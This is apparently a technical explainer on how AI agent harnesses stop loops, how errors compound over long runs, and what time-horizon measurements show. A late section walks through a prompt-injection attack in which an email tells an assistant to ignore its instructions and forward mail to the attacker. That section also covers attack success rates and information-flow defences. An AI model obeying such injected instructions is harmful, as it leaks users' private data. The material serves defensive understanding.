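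To explain an action, an auditor therefore needs the exact input to the call that produced it. A harness can save this without storing all 1,475,000 tokens of the earlier example by storing each message once and recording every cut or replacement. But with Codex, a perfect copy of every request still includes the encrypted compaction item, so an outside auditor can't tell whether an instruction missing from the readable part still reached the model.

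## When the loop stops

The basic planner finishes only when the model replies without requesting a tool. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, follows the same rule. Anthropic notes that without limits, Claude Code can run for a long time on an open-ended request such as "improve this codebase". Harnesses therefore usually have several other ways to stop the loop.

| What ends the run | Who controls it | What the user gets |
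|---|---|---|
| A reply without a tool call | The model | The reply |
| A call to a completion tool | The model, unless the harness refuses | A summary, often with a status |
| An iteration limit | The developer | Usually an error |
| A spending or time limit | The developer | Usually an error |
| A repeated-action detector | Fixed rules in the harness | A question or an error |
| An interruption | The user | The work so far |

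In an example from Anthropic, a user asks Claude Code to fix some failing tests. The agent runs the tests, reads two files, edits the code and reruns the tests, then reports success. This takes four iterations (Anthropic calls them turns). With a limit of two, the run would stop before the edit. With a limit of three, the agent would fix the bug but the run would end with an error and no closing message, so an error at the limit doesn't necessarily mean that the task failed.

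OpenAI's developer guide *Running agents* describes a harness that also raises an error at the limit by default. The developer can replace the error with a fallback answer, such as a request to narrow the task. The user then receives a reply that looks like the agent's but that the developer wrote in advance.

Spending limits are less exact than iteration limits. Claude Code gets the price of a model call only after the response arrives, so a run can exceed its budget by the cost of one response, plus whatever any sub-agents spend before they stop.

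A harness can also continue a run after the model signals that it is done. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an open-source programming agent. Before accepting that signal, OpenDev's harness checks for unfinished items on the to-do list and new messages from the user. If it finds any, the run continues. OpenDev also checks at six points in each iteration whether the user has interrupted it.

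### Detecting repetition

Bui added a repetition detector after seeing agents repeatedly make the same call, for example to read a file that didn't exist. Before running a tool call, OpenDev turns the tool's name and inputs into a hash, a short code that is the same whenever the text is the same. It keeps the hashes of the last 20 calls. If one of them appears three times, OpenDev runs no tools in that iteration and adds a warning to the conversation telling the model to try a different approach.

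If the same call comes up again after the warning, the harness pauses and asks the user whether to allow it. Bui's reason for the pause is that a model can ignore a warning. (The pseudocode in the same paper leaves out the warning and pauses at the third occurrence.)

Because the hash doesn't cover the tool's result, an agent that checks three times whether a long build has finished would trigger the warning, even if waiting is right. But an agent that keeps cycling through ten different calls would never trigger it, because each call appears only twice among the last 20.

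Other harnesses detect loops differently. The one that Fan and colleagues used counts only identical calls in a row. It adds a reminder after five and ends the run after eight identical failures. OpenHands, another open-source programming agent, compares results as well as calls, and checks for two actions that keep alternating. OpenRouter, a company that gives programmers access to many models, warns that its detector misses loops in which the inputs change, as they would if an agent kept searching for the same thing in slightly different words.

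Repetition is a sign that a run is going badly. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) define a loop as a tool call that repeats an earlier one and gets the same result. They tested six Qwen and Gemini models in harnesses that summarized long conversations. On average, 59.5% of the runs with a loop failed, compared with 33.4% of the runs without one.

Loops are more common when the model sees summaries instead of the full conversation. Qwen3-8B, a small model, looped in 29.0% of runs with the full conversation and 57.3% with summaries. When the researchers removed only the record of the latest call, the model repeated that call in 48.8% of samples, compared with 3.3% when the record was present.

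Preventing repeated calls doesn't necessarily make a run succeed. Chen and colleagues tried a harness that blocked repeated calls and returned the earlier result instead. Qwen3-8B still requested a call it had already made in 71.3% of tasks, about as often as without the block. Training the model on its own loops was much more effective, cutting the share of runs with a loop from 57.3% to 6.1%. But the success rate rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%, so most of the looping runs would probably have failed anyway. The same training helped the larger Qwen3-32B more, raising its success rate from 37.7% to 44.8%.

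A completion tool works only if the harness recognizes the call, so a run sometimes continues after the model has tried to end it. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes an agent that wrote that it was giving up because the system didn't respond to its tool calls, and added a call to a "give_up" tool. The run went on, and the agent wrote the same thing again.

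### Loops without a limit

Some agents have no limit at all. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, call an agent's loop infinite if it can keep making costly calls or adding to the conversation and no effective limit covers it. Their main example comes from a GitHub project called Bisheng. In simplified form, the code is:

```
1   finish_reason = None
2   while finish_reason is None or finish_reason == "tool_calls":
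3       reply = model(messages)
4       finish_reason = reply.finish_reason
5       for call in reply.tool_calls:
6           if call.name == "$web_search":
7               messages = messages + [reply, Tool(call.inputs)]
8           else:
9               break
10  return reply
```

The program queries the model (line 3) and records why the reply ended (line 4). If the model requested a web search, the program adds two messages to the conversation (line 7) and goes back to line 2. If the model requested any other tool, the program queries the model again with the same messages. The program leaves the outer loop only when a reply ends for some reason other than a tool call. The "break" in line 9 leaves only the inner loop that starts in line 5.

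The basic planner has the same weakness, but it is harder to notice in Bisheng because the loop is inside a wrapper that the rest of the program treats as a single model call. An iteration limit elsewhere in the program would count the whole loop as one call, however often it repeated. Hou and colleagues therefore check whether a limit covers the part that repeats, not just whether the program contains one.

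The researchers wrote a tool that uses static analysis (examining source code without running it) to find loops with no effective limit, and applied it to 6,549 Python agent projects. The tool found 340 candidates, which GPT-5.5 narrowed down to 74. The researchers then read the code and confirmed 68 cases in 47 projects. The other six had limits that were hard to trace, such as a toolkit's default setting. A case counted as confirmed if no effective limit covered the loop, whether or not anyone had seen the agent run forever.

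The most common type, with 17 cases, was retrying after a failure. The LiteRAG project, for example, repeatedly requests a plan from the model until it gets one it can read and accept, with no limit on the number of attempts. Ark stops after one reminder. Another 16 cases were loops of tool calls, including one in an assistant published by NVIDIA. Whenever the model's reply is empty, that assistant adds the message "Respond with a real output" and queries the model again, also without a limit.

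The 47 projects are 0.7% of the total, but the true share is probably higher. Hou and colleagues found seven more cases when they checked the alerts from two other methods. The GPT-5.5 step was also unstable, keeping only 64 of the 68 confirmed cases in one repeat run on the same candidates and 60 in another.

Static analysis can't show whether a loop with a limit makes progress. An agent that rereads the same file until it reaches a limit of 50 iterations would pass the check. Hou and colleagues exclude this kind of failure because it depends on the model's output during the run, which isn't in the source code.

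### A proof that the loop ends

With an iteration limit, it is possible to prove that the loop ends. Qin Liu (2026), in *λ_A*, describes agents in a version of the lambda calculus, a small formal language for defining and applying functions. The loop becomes a recursion with a counter that goes down:

```
fix_0 e v  →  v
fix_n e v  →  e (λx. fix_(n−1) e x) v      (for n > 0)
```

Here *e* is the body of the loop, *v* is the current state of the conversation, and *n* is the number of iterations left. The part in brackets is a function that the body can call to continue the loop with an updated conversation *x*. In each iteration, the body queries the model, runs the tool it requests, and calls this function. If the model requests a tool named "terminate", the body ends the loop early by returning without calling the function. If the model never requests that tool, the first rule ends the loop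 when *n* reaches zero.

Liu proves by induction that the loop takes at most *n* iterations. This is true for *n* = 0. For a larger *n*, the body runs once and continues the loop at most once, with *n* − 1 iterations left. If the rest takes at most *n* − 1 iterations, the total is at most 1 + (*n* − 1) = *n*. Nothing the model writes can change the counter. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) uses a similar argument for a loop that also has other stop signals. None of those signals can switch off the counter, so the loop ends even if they all fail.

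Liu's proof assumes that every model call and tool call eventually returns, but Liu acknowledges that real calls may not, for example because of timeouts. A shell command that never finishes could keep an agent in its first iteration forever, so a harness also needs time limits.

The proof also assumes that the body continues the loop at most once per iteration. Ordinary agents meet this condition, but the language's standard rules for functions would allow a body that splits a task in two and continues the loop for each half. Such a run would still end, but it could take up to 2^*n* − 1 iterations, over a million for *n* = 20.

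Liu also derives a limit on the cost of a run:

```
cost ≤ n · max c_i
```

Each *c_i* is the price of one model or tool call the agent can make. Liu calculates a maximum cost of $0.20 for 20 iterations with model calls at $0.01 each.

This formula counts only one paid call per iteration, but an iteration often includes both a model call and a tool call. If each costs $0.01, the maximum for 20 iterations is $0.40. Liu's own test of the formula counts two calls per iteration, and the paper gives $0.40 there as an example of a guaranteed maximum. One agent in the test had a limit of 20 iterations, which allowed 40 calls, but it made only 15.

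Model calls also get more expensive as the conversation grows. In the earlier example of a growing prompt, the 20th input is almost five times as long as the first. A limit based on the price of an early call could therefore be far too low. The safe choice is the price of a call that fills the whole context window. If that is *M*, the dearest tool call costs *T*, and the model can request at most *k* tools per reply, then

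```
cost ≤ n · (M + k·T)
```

apart from the cost of any summaries. This limit holds, but it will usually be much higher than the real bill.

Liu gives two different accounts of what the loop returns when the counter reaches zero. In the paper's overview, it returns ⊥, which stands for a stuck computation, but in the formal rule above, it returns *v*, the unchanged input. The difference would matter to a programmer because the rest of the program can detect ⊥ as a failure but could treat an unfinished *v* as an answer. The errors that Anthropic's and OpenAI's harnesses produce are closer to ⊥.

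Liu also checked 835 agent configuration files from GitHub and found that 483 had no "terminate" tool. Of these, 300 used a toolkit that supplies another way to stop, 95 had only an iteration limit, and 88 had neither. Liu considers the 88 real risks, but the check covered only configuration files, so some of these agents may have a limit in their code.

### Stopping too early

A limit doesn't prevent an agent from stopping before the work is done. In *AUTOLAB*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models 36 tasks that involved improving something that already worked, such as a slow program. The agents had between 2 and 12 hours per task and could submit at any time. GPT-5.4 and Grok-4-20 often submitted after very little exploration, with plenty of time left. They averaged 0.36 and 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.68.

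One task was to speed up a calculation that took about 750 milliseconds. Claude Opus 4.6 reduced the time to 18 milliseconds by changing and measuring the program 44 times over about 40 minutes. Even in its best run, Grok-4-20 ran the test script only once before stopping.

Some models ran out of time without submitting anything. In 9 of its 12 runs on GPU tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro spent so long reasoning that it took fewer than ten actions before time ran out. An iteration limit wouldn't have caught this, because the model took so few actions.

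Xu and colleagues conclude that persistence predicts success better than the quality of the first attempt. They also tested a harness whose prompt told agents not to submit at the first pass. On 25 of the tasks, Kimi-K2.6 averaged 0.64 in this harness and 0.21 in a simpler one, though each run cost about five times as much. But GPT-5.4 scored slightly lower with the new prompt than in the standard harness and did best in the simple one, so stopping early may not be the main reason for its low score.

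*When May an Agent Stop?* (Jason Liu, 2026) tested a stricter way to prevent early stopping. To finish, the agent must link every claim in its answer to recorded tool results. Ordinary code then checks that these results exist, concern the right item and date, and produce the claimed value.

With the strict check, no agent stopped too early in the 66 runs that began with incomplete evidence. Agents stopped too early in 40 of those runs with an existing checker and in 18 when a language model reviewed the full record. The language model also wrongly sent agents back to work in 21 of the 66 runs that began with complete evidence. The strict check used about 4,650 more tokens per run than the existing checker.

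The tasks were small, artificial data questions, and the check relies on someone specifying beforehand what each answer must contain. Such a specification is hard to write for tasks like those in AUTOLAB, where the agent starts with a working answer and has to judge whether improving it further is worth the time.

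## How errors carry from one step to the next

An iteration limit guarantees that a run ends, but a longer run gives the agent more chances to make a mistake. Each mistake also becomes part of the input to later model calls unless the harness removes it.

The simplest model ignores that second problem. Suppose each step succeeds with probability *p*, whatever happened before, and a single failure ruins the run. Then *n* steps succeed with probability *p*^*n*:

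| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Steps until success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 95% | 61% | 0.7% | 138 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 |

The middle row also applies to an agent that gets 1% of its steps wrong but repairs half of those mistakes after a failed test or an error message. Only 0.5% of its steps leave an uncorrected error, so its chance of completing 100 steps is 61%, rather than the 37% it would have without repairs.

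Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to give the number of steps *H* that an agent can complete with success rate *s*:

```
H = ln(s) / ln(p)
```

An improvement from 99% to 99.9% per step looks small on a test of single steps, but it lets the agent complete tasks ten times as long. Short tests can therefore make progress look slower than it is. The formula assumes that the success rate per step is constant and that agents never correct themselves. In real agents, the rate changes in ways that lower the chance of completing a task, but agents also correct some of their errors, which raises it.

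### Mistakes that stay in the conversation

Sinha and colleagues gave models a task that needs no planning. The prompt contained a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models they tested got the first step right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than an even chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per step, that chance would not have dropped to about half until turn 69.

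Accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, so one wrong total did not make every later turn count as wrong. The growing length of the input could have caused the decline, since models are less accurate on long inputs. To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier mistakes, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

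With a fully correct history, accuracy was somewhat lower at turn 100 than at the start because the conversation was longer. It fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, even though the number of turns stayed the same. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning. Much larger models, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history but still did worse after one with errors. This may be because models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them.

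The effect disappeared when Qwen3 models reasoned before answering. They were about as accurate at turn 100 even when all their earlier answers were wrong, perhaps because their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Most agents now use reasoning models, but they may not get the same protection, because an agent often has to build on its earlier work, such as a file it has already changed.

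Tests on other models are less reassuring. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compared how often models solved spatial puzzles with and without earlier wrong answers in the conversation. If wrong answers had the same small effect on every puzzle, the two sets of results would be strongly correlated. With two wrong answers in the model's own earlier turns, the correlation was 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and only 0.13 for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1's usual success rate on a puzzle therefore barely predicted its success rate after two wrong answers. The correlations don't measure how far accuracy fell.

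A step can also get harder because the task around it is longer. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave two open reasoning models the same problem at two lengths and compared only the first steps, which both versions shared. In all four experiments, average accuracy on those steps was lower when the task had twice as many steps in total. The longer version also gave the model longer lists to look things up in, and these accounted for the largest part of the drop.

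Conversations with people can go wrong in a similar way. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, gave 15 models either a complete request or the same information spread over several turns. Spreading the information out lowered performance by an average of 39% across six kinds of tasks. The models' best results got only a little worse, but the models became much less consistent. Laban and Hayashi conclude that a model that goes wrong during a conversation doesn't recover.

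Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the gap between single-turn and multi-turn performance to models misreading what the user wants, rather than to a loss of ability. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, closed most of the gap in small models of 3 to 14 billion parameters by training them to answer a request spread over several turns as they would a complete one. The models reached 92% to 100% of their single-turn performance. They report that even leading models still have the gap. An agent usually gets its whole request at the start, so the 39% figure doesn't apply to it directly. But it receives many facts piecemeal from its tools, and it could commit to a guess too early in the same way.

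The best evidence about agents doing realistic work comes from *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which studied 2,518 runs on programming, terminal and science tasks. The programming and terminal runs had a label for every step. A step counted as wrong if it was a bad decision given what the agent knew at the time and it led away from any solution.

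| Chance that the next step is wrong | Programming | Terminal tasks |
|---|---|---|
| After a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| After a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |

If steps were independent, the two rows would be equal. If the chance of a mistake depends only on whether the previous step was wrong, these figures mean that wrong steps come in runs averaging 1.7 steps in programming and 2.4 on terminal tasks.

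Some of this clustering probably occurs because a hard task makes every step more likely to be wrong, even if no mistake causes another. Rahman and colleagues therefore had language models judge whether each mistake was new or followed from an earlier one. The share of new mistakes fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third, although two judges agreed only moderately on which mistakes were new. Early mistakes often included false assumptions about the setup, such as relying on a program that wasn't installed.

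### Feedback and recovery

After a first mistake, agents in Rahman and colleagues' study solved the task in 30.5% of runs. On programming tasks, agents failed to notice 76% of their mistakes when reasoning, but solved the task 72% of the time because failing tests and error messages exposed the problem. On terminal tasks, agents usually noticed the mistake but solved the task only 19% of the time. The researchers attribute the difference to poorer feedback, though the terminal tasks may also have been harder. In either case, a single repair rate, such as the half assumed earlier, would not fit both kinds of task.

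*Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled test. GPT-5.2 had to translate the statements of 400 graduate-level theorems from English into Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematics, without having to prove them. The researchers switched three tools on and off in all eight combinations: Lean's compiler, which returns precise error messages; a search tool for definitions in Lean's library; and a smaller, specialized model that could write a first draft. With all three tools, the agent could take up to 24 steps. A translation succeeded if it compiled and two language models judged that it kept the theorem's meaning.

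| Tools | Compiled | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.3% | 19.8% |
| Search and draft | 50.0% | 36.0% |
| Compiler only | 91.5% | 61.3% |
| All three | 89.5% | 60.5% |

Averaged over the combinations, the compiler raised the success rate by 32.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 28.7 to 35.9. Search added 6.8 points, and the draft added 0.9, which could be due to chance. Without tools the model had only one attempt, so some of the gain over that version comes from having a loop. But adding the compiler to an agent that already had a loop and the search tool raised its success rate from 33.0% to 62.0%.

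Feedback helps an agent repair only the kinds of mistakes it reveals. With the compiler as the only check, about 30% of the translations compiled but had the wrong meaning, because the compiler rejects invalid Lean but accepts a valid statement of the wrong theorem. Ark had a similar problem when its changes passed the available tests but failed the hidden ones.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, reports that self-correction without an outside check doesn't reliably improve a model's reasoning and can make it worse. One proposed explanation is that stronger models make fewer but deeper mistakes, which they are less able to find by checking their own work. If so, stronger models won't necessarily be better at correcting themselves.

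In tests for *ReflectPO* (2026), Qwen3-8B, a small model, made at least one error in 79% of runs on one benchmark of multi-turn tool use and 96% on another. It didn't consistently notice these errors or recover from them.

### Time horizons

The number of steps is a poor measure of a task's length, because one agent may need ten steps where another needs fifty. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead uses the time a skilled person needs. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve of success against task length. A two-hour horizon refers to the person's working time, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

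In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord applied the simple model to these curves. He suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. The 50% horizon is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay. The agent succeeds on 25% of tasks twice that long and 12.5% of tasks three times that long, and its 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon.

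That last prediction was already slightly off. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data:

```
success(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)
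```

Here *t* is the task's length and *λ* sets the overall scale. If *k* is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if *k* is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of *k* were below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6, compared with about 0.37 for humans. For an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, the two versions give very different predictions:

| | Constant rate | *k* = 0.6 |
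|---|---|---|
| Success on a 40-hour task | 6% | 20% |
| Longest task with 99% success | 9 minutes | 31 seconds |

The type of curve METR uses fits slightly better than Hamilton's and gives 99% horizons about 20 times as long. As Ord acknowledges, the data don't show which curve is right, so it is very uncertain which tasks agents can do with near-perfect reliability.

Zhao objects, more fundamentally, that a curve drawn across different tasks can't show how the failure rate changes within one task. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of getting through each hour, and half are hard, with a 20% chance. The agent then succeeds on 55% of one-hour tasks and 33% of four-hour tasks, whereas a constant rate based on the one-hour result would predict only 9% at four hours. The failure rate is constant within every task, but it seems to fall because nearly all the four-hour tasks the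 agent completes are easy ones. Zhao proves that curves like METR's are compatible even with a failure rate that rises during each task.

METR's earlier tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. On November 20, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements using much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing an article in The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. The 2025 paper had found a doubling time of about seven months.

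Models do worse when a task requires judgement. When METR had them design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

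Equal growth in an AI's time horizon doesn't always mean equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 228 tasks and found that those taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

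Horizons on real work may be far shorter. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) reports that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's internal figures and 41 times as long as those from Google's. METR also warns that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, because they are self-contained and most have clear criteria for success.

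### Variation between runs

A time horizon is an average, and two runs of the same agent on the same task can go very differently. Suppose a program shows the wrong date. In one run, the model searches the code for "date", finds the faulty function and fixes it. In another, it happens to sample "calendar", finds an old, unused file and edits that. The runs first differ by a single word, but that word changes the search results, which change the edit, and from then on the agent is working on a different version of the project.

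How often this changes the outcome depends on the task. METR gives figures for GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every task were a coin toss, the chance of four successes in four runs would be 6%. With METR's split, and even odds on the mixed third, it is

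```
1/3 + 1/3 · (1/2)^4  ≈  35%
```

An agent that completes half the tasks reliably and one that completes every task half the time both have an average success rate of 50%, so a user can't tell from the average alone which to expect.

Across all of METR's data, every run of a model on a given task had the same result in 83% of cases. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that independent runs would agree in about 60%. The 83% includes many tasks that were far too easy or too hard for the model, so it understates the variation on tasks near the model's limit. Merlet Echavarría, whose analysis Zhao cites, found that the ordinary 50% horizon is about 2.3 to 2.4 times as long as the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of succeeding in all four runs.

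Repeated runs of the same task also help test whether the failure rate falls during a task. The more the runs on each task agree, the more of the apparent fall comes from differences between tasks. In Zhao's model, Merlet Echavarría's figures correspond to a *k* of about 1.6, which would mean that the failure rate rises during a task, but only if the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. METR's data can't test this assumption because each task has only one length. In Zhao's experiments, the early steps were harder in the longer version of a task.

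Users can benefit from the variation if they can pick out the good runs. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model to judge whether a run had gone wrong. Using it to choose among several runs per task raised the success rate from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench, and from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench. This works when each run has its own copy of the project and the harness can throw away the copies from rejected runs. If the runs send emails or make payments, discarding a bad run doesn't undo them.

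## How text read by a tool can steer later actions

One sampled word can change an agent's later actions. So can a prompt injection, such as a sentence in an email that the agent follows as an instruction when it should only have read it.

Take the earlier request to send a manager a summary of recent emails about a project, here called Project X. In the attack that Costa and colleagues describe, one of the emails comes from an attacker. It tells the assistant to ignore its instructions and send the top email in the mailbox to the attacker's address. With the basic planner, the run could go like this:

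1. The model reads the user's request and calls the tool that fetches emails.
2. The planner adds the emails to the conversation, including the attacker's, and queries the model again.
3. The model writes a call that sends the top email to the attacker.
4. The newest message is a tool call, so the planner passes it on and the loop runs it.

The attacker needed only the user's email address. Markers in the model's input identify the emails as a tool result, but those markers are also tokens in the same sequence as the user's request. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, an article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains that a model doesn't inherently distinguish data from instructions and only predicts the next token. SQL injection is an older attack in which someone types a database command into, say, a form field for a name. Programmers can prevent it by sending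 their own command separately from the data, so the database never interprets the data as a command. Language models have no such separation, and the NCSC thinks it very possible that no one will ever fully eliminate prompt injection.

### How well current models resist

Companies now train their models to ignore injected instructions, which has made attacks much less likely to succeed. Each test in the AgentDojo benchmark pairs a user task with one of 36 attacks and plants the attacker's text in data that the tools return. In 2025, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks on a basic planner with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) reports that standard attacks on the same benchmark succeed on the first try in 0% to 2.2% of cases with six current models.

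The same models did worse when the attacker's goal was close to the user's own task. GPT-5.6 Sol produced the incorrect result the attacker wanted on the first try in 13.7% of cases, and at least once in three tries in 32.4%. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 3.4% and 7.5%. Attacks succeeded less often when the goal was close to the user's task but openly harmful.

Companies report even better results for their newest models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the share of injection attempts that failed in the company's automated test rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Anthropic's browser agent in 129 test scenarios. But an attacker who can keep trying may still succeed. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, the chance of at least one success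 would reach 50% after about 330 attempts.

People also find attacks that fixed tests don't contain. In a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across the models.

The hardest recent test comes from Google DeepMind. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) gave an automated attacker up to 320 attempts in each of 100 scenarios to make a model call an unrelated tool. The table shows how often models resisted the strongest attacker.

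| Model | Resisted 150 attempts | Resisted all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon had resisted 150 attempts in every scenario against three weaker attackers, so a perfect score may only mean the attacker was too weak. The test was harsher than normal use in some ways. The attacker's goals were harmless, so a model couldn't recognize an attack by the damage it would do, and the researchers had switched off Google's defences outside the model.

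The programmer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that training has made these attacks much harder. He still advises against using an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage, because even 6,000 failed attempts don't guarantee that a cleverer one will fail.

### Labels

A harness can also refuse dangerous calls without having to recognize an attack. Costa and colleagues do this with information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s that attaches labels to data and tracks them as a program runs. One label records whether the data are trusted or untrusted, and another whether they are public or secret. When a program combines data, the result takes the more restrictive label of each kind:

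```
trusted ⊔ untrusted  =  untrusted
public  ⊔ secret     =  secret
```

The symbol ⊔ is called a join. If an agent combines a public, untrusted web page with a secret, trusted company record, the result is secret and untrusted.

A secrecy label can also list who may read something. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a text based on both.

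The harness labels data when a tool returns it. It normally treats the user's request and the system message as trusted and public. Emails are untrusted, and Costa and colleagues infer that an email's permitted readers are its sender and recipients.

The model's replies need labels too. An email can change which tool a model calls without any of the email's words appearing in the call, and no one can reliably trace such influence through the model. The harness therefore gives each reply the join of all the labels in the model's input. This is safe but often too strict, because every later reply is untrusted for as long as an untrusted message stays in the conversation. Compaction doesn't help, since the model writes the summary after reading the untrusted text. Costa and colleagues mention a more permissive method, which finds the messages that influenced a reply and regenerates the reply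 from only those, but they don't use it.

With labels, the planning loop looks like this:

```
1   def loop(state, data, message):
2       state, action = planner(state, message)
3       if action is Query(history, tools):
4           reply = model(history, tools)
5           reply.label = join(history.label, tools.label)
6           return loop(state, data, reply)
7       if action is MakeCall(tool, inputs):
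8           if not policy(action):
9               abort
10          data, result = tool(data, inputs)
11          result.label = join(action.label, label of all data read)
12          return loop(state, data, Tool(result))
13      if action is Finish(answer):
14          return answer
```

The new parts label the model's reply (line 5), check each call against a policy (lines 8 and 9) and label the result (line 11). Anything the tool writes gets the same label as the tool's result, so if the agent saves untrusted text in a file, the text is still untrusted when the agent reads it back.

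Costa and colleagues use two basic policies, which *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) calls *trusted action* and *permitted flow*. A trusted action policy allows a call only if the model chose it in a trusted conversation. A permitted flow policy allows a call that sends data only if every recipient may read the data. Permitted flow doesn't prevent an injection from hijacking the agent, but the agent can then send people only what they may already read. In the AgentDojo tests, bank transfers and password changes had to be trusted actions, while an email could satisfy either policy.

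### The refused email

Suppose the emails about Project X went to the user and various colleagues, but the attacker's email went only to the user. The labels then change as follows:

| Newest item | Trust | Who may read the whole conversation |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Trusted | Anyone |
| A call to read the emails | Trusted | Anyone |
| The emails | Untrusted | Only the user |
| A call to send the top email to the attacker | Untrusted | Only the user |

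The harness refuses the last call for two reasons. The model wrote the call after reading untrusted text, so it isn't a trusted action, and the attacker isn't allowed to read the other emails, so it isn't a permitted flow either. In Costa and colleagues' pseudocode, a refusal aborts the run, but in their tests the model received the refusal as a tool result and could try something else.

The harness would also block the summary from being sent to the manager. The model writes the summary after reading the same emails, so the call to send it has the same label as the attacker's call. Even without the attack, the harness would block the summary unless the manager was a sender or recipient of every email. The labels record only where text came from, so they mark honest and malicious emails alike as untrusted.

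### Hiding only what is untrusted

Costa and colleagues' full planner, FIDES, is designed to let more legitimate calls through. Like the variable-passing planner, it can store a result in memory and show the model only a variable name, but it does this only for the parts of a result that would make the conversation's label more restrictive. If the harness trusts an email's date but not its body, the model sees the date and a variable name in place of the body.

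To summarize the hidden text, FIDES uses the second model without tools described earlier, an arrangement that Willison named the dual-LLM pattern in 2023. In simplified form, the calls for the project summary are:

```
read_emails(project="X")
query_llm(prompt="Summarize the progress", input=#read_emails_0)
send_message(to=manager, message=#query_llm_0)
```

The second model receives the attacker's instruction and may follow it, but it can only produce text. FIDES stores that text as #query_llm_0 and labels it untrusted. The main model's context still contains no untrusted text when it calls the tool to send the message, so the call is a trusted action. The manager's address comes from the user's request or another trusted source, and the policy allows the message itself to be untrusted.

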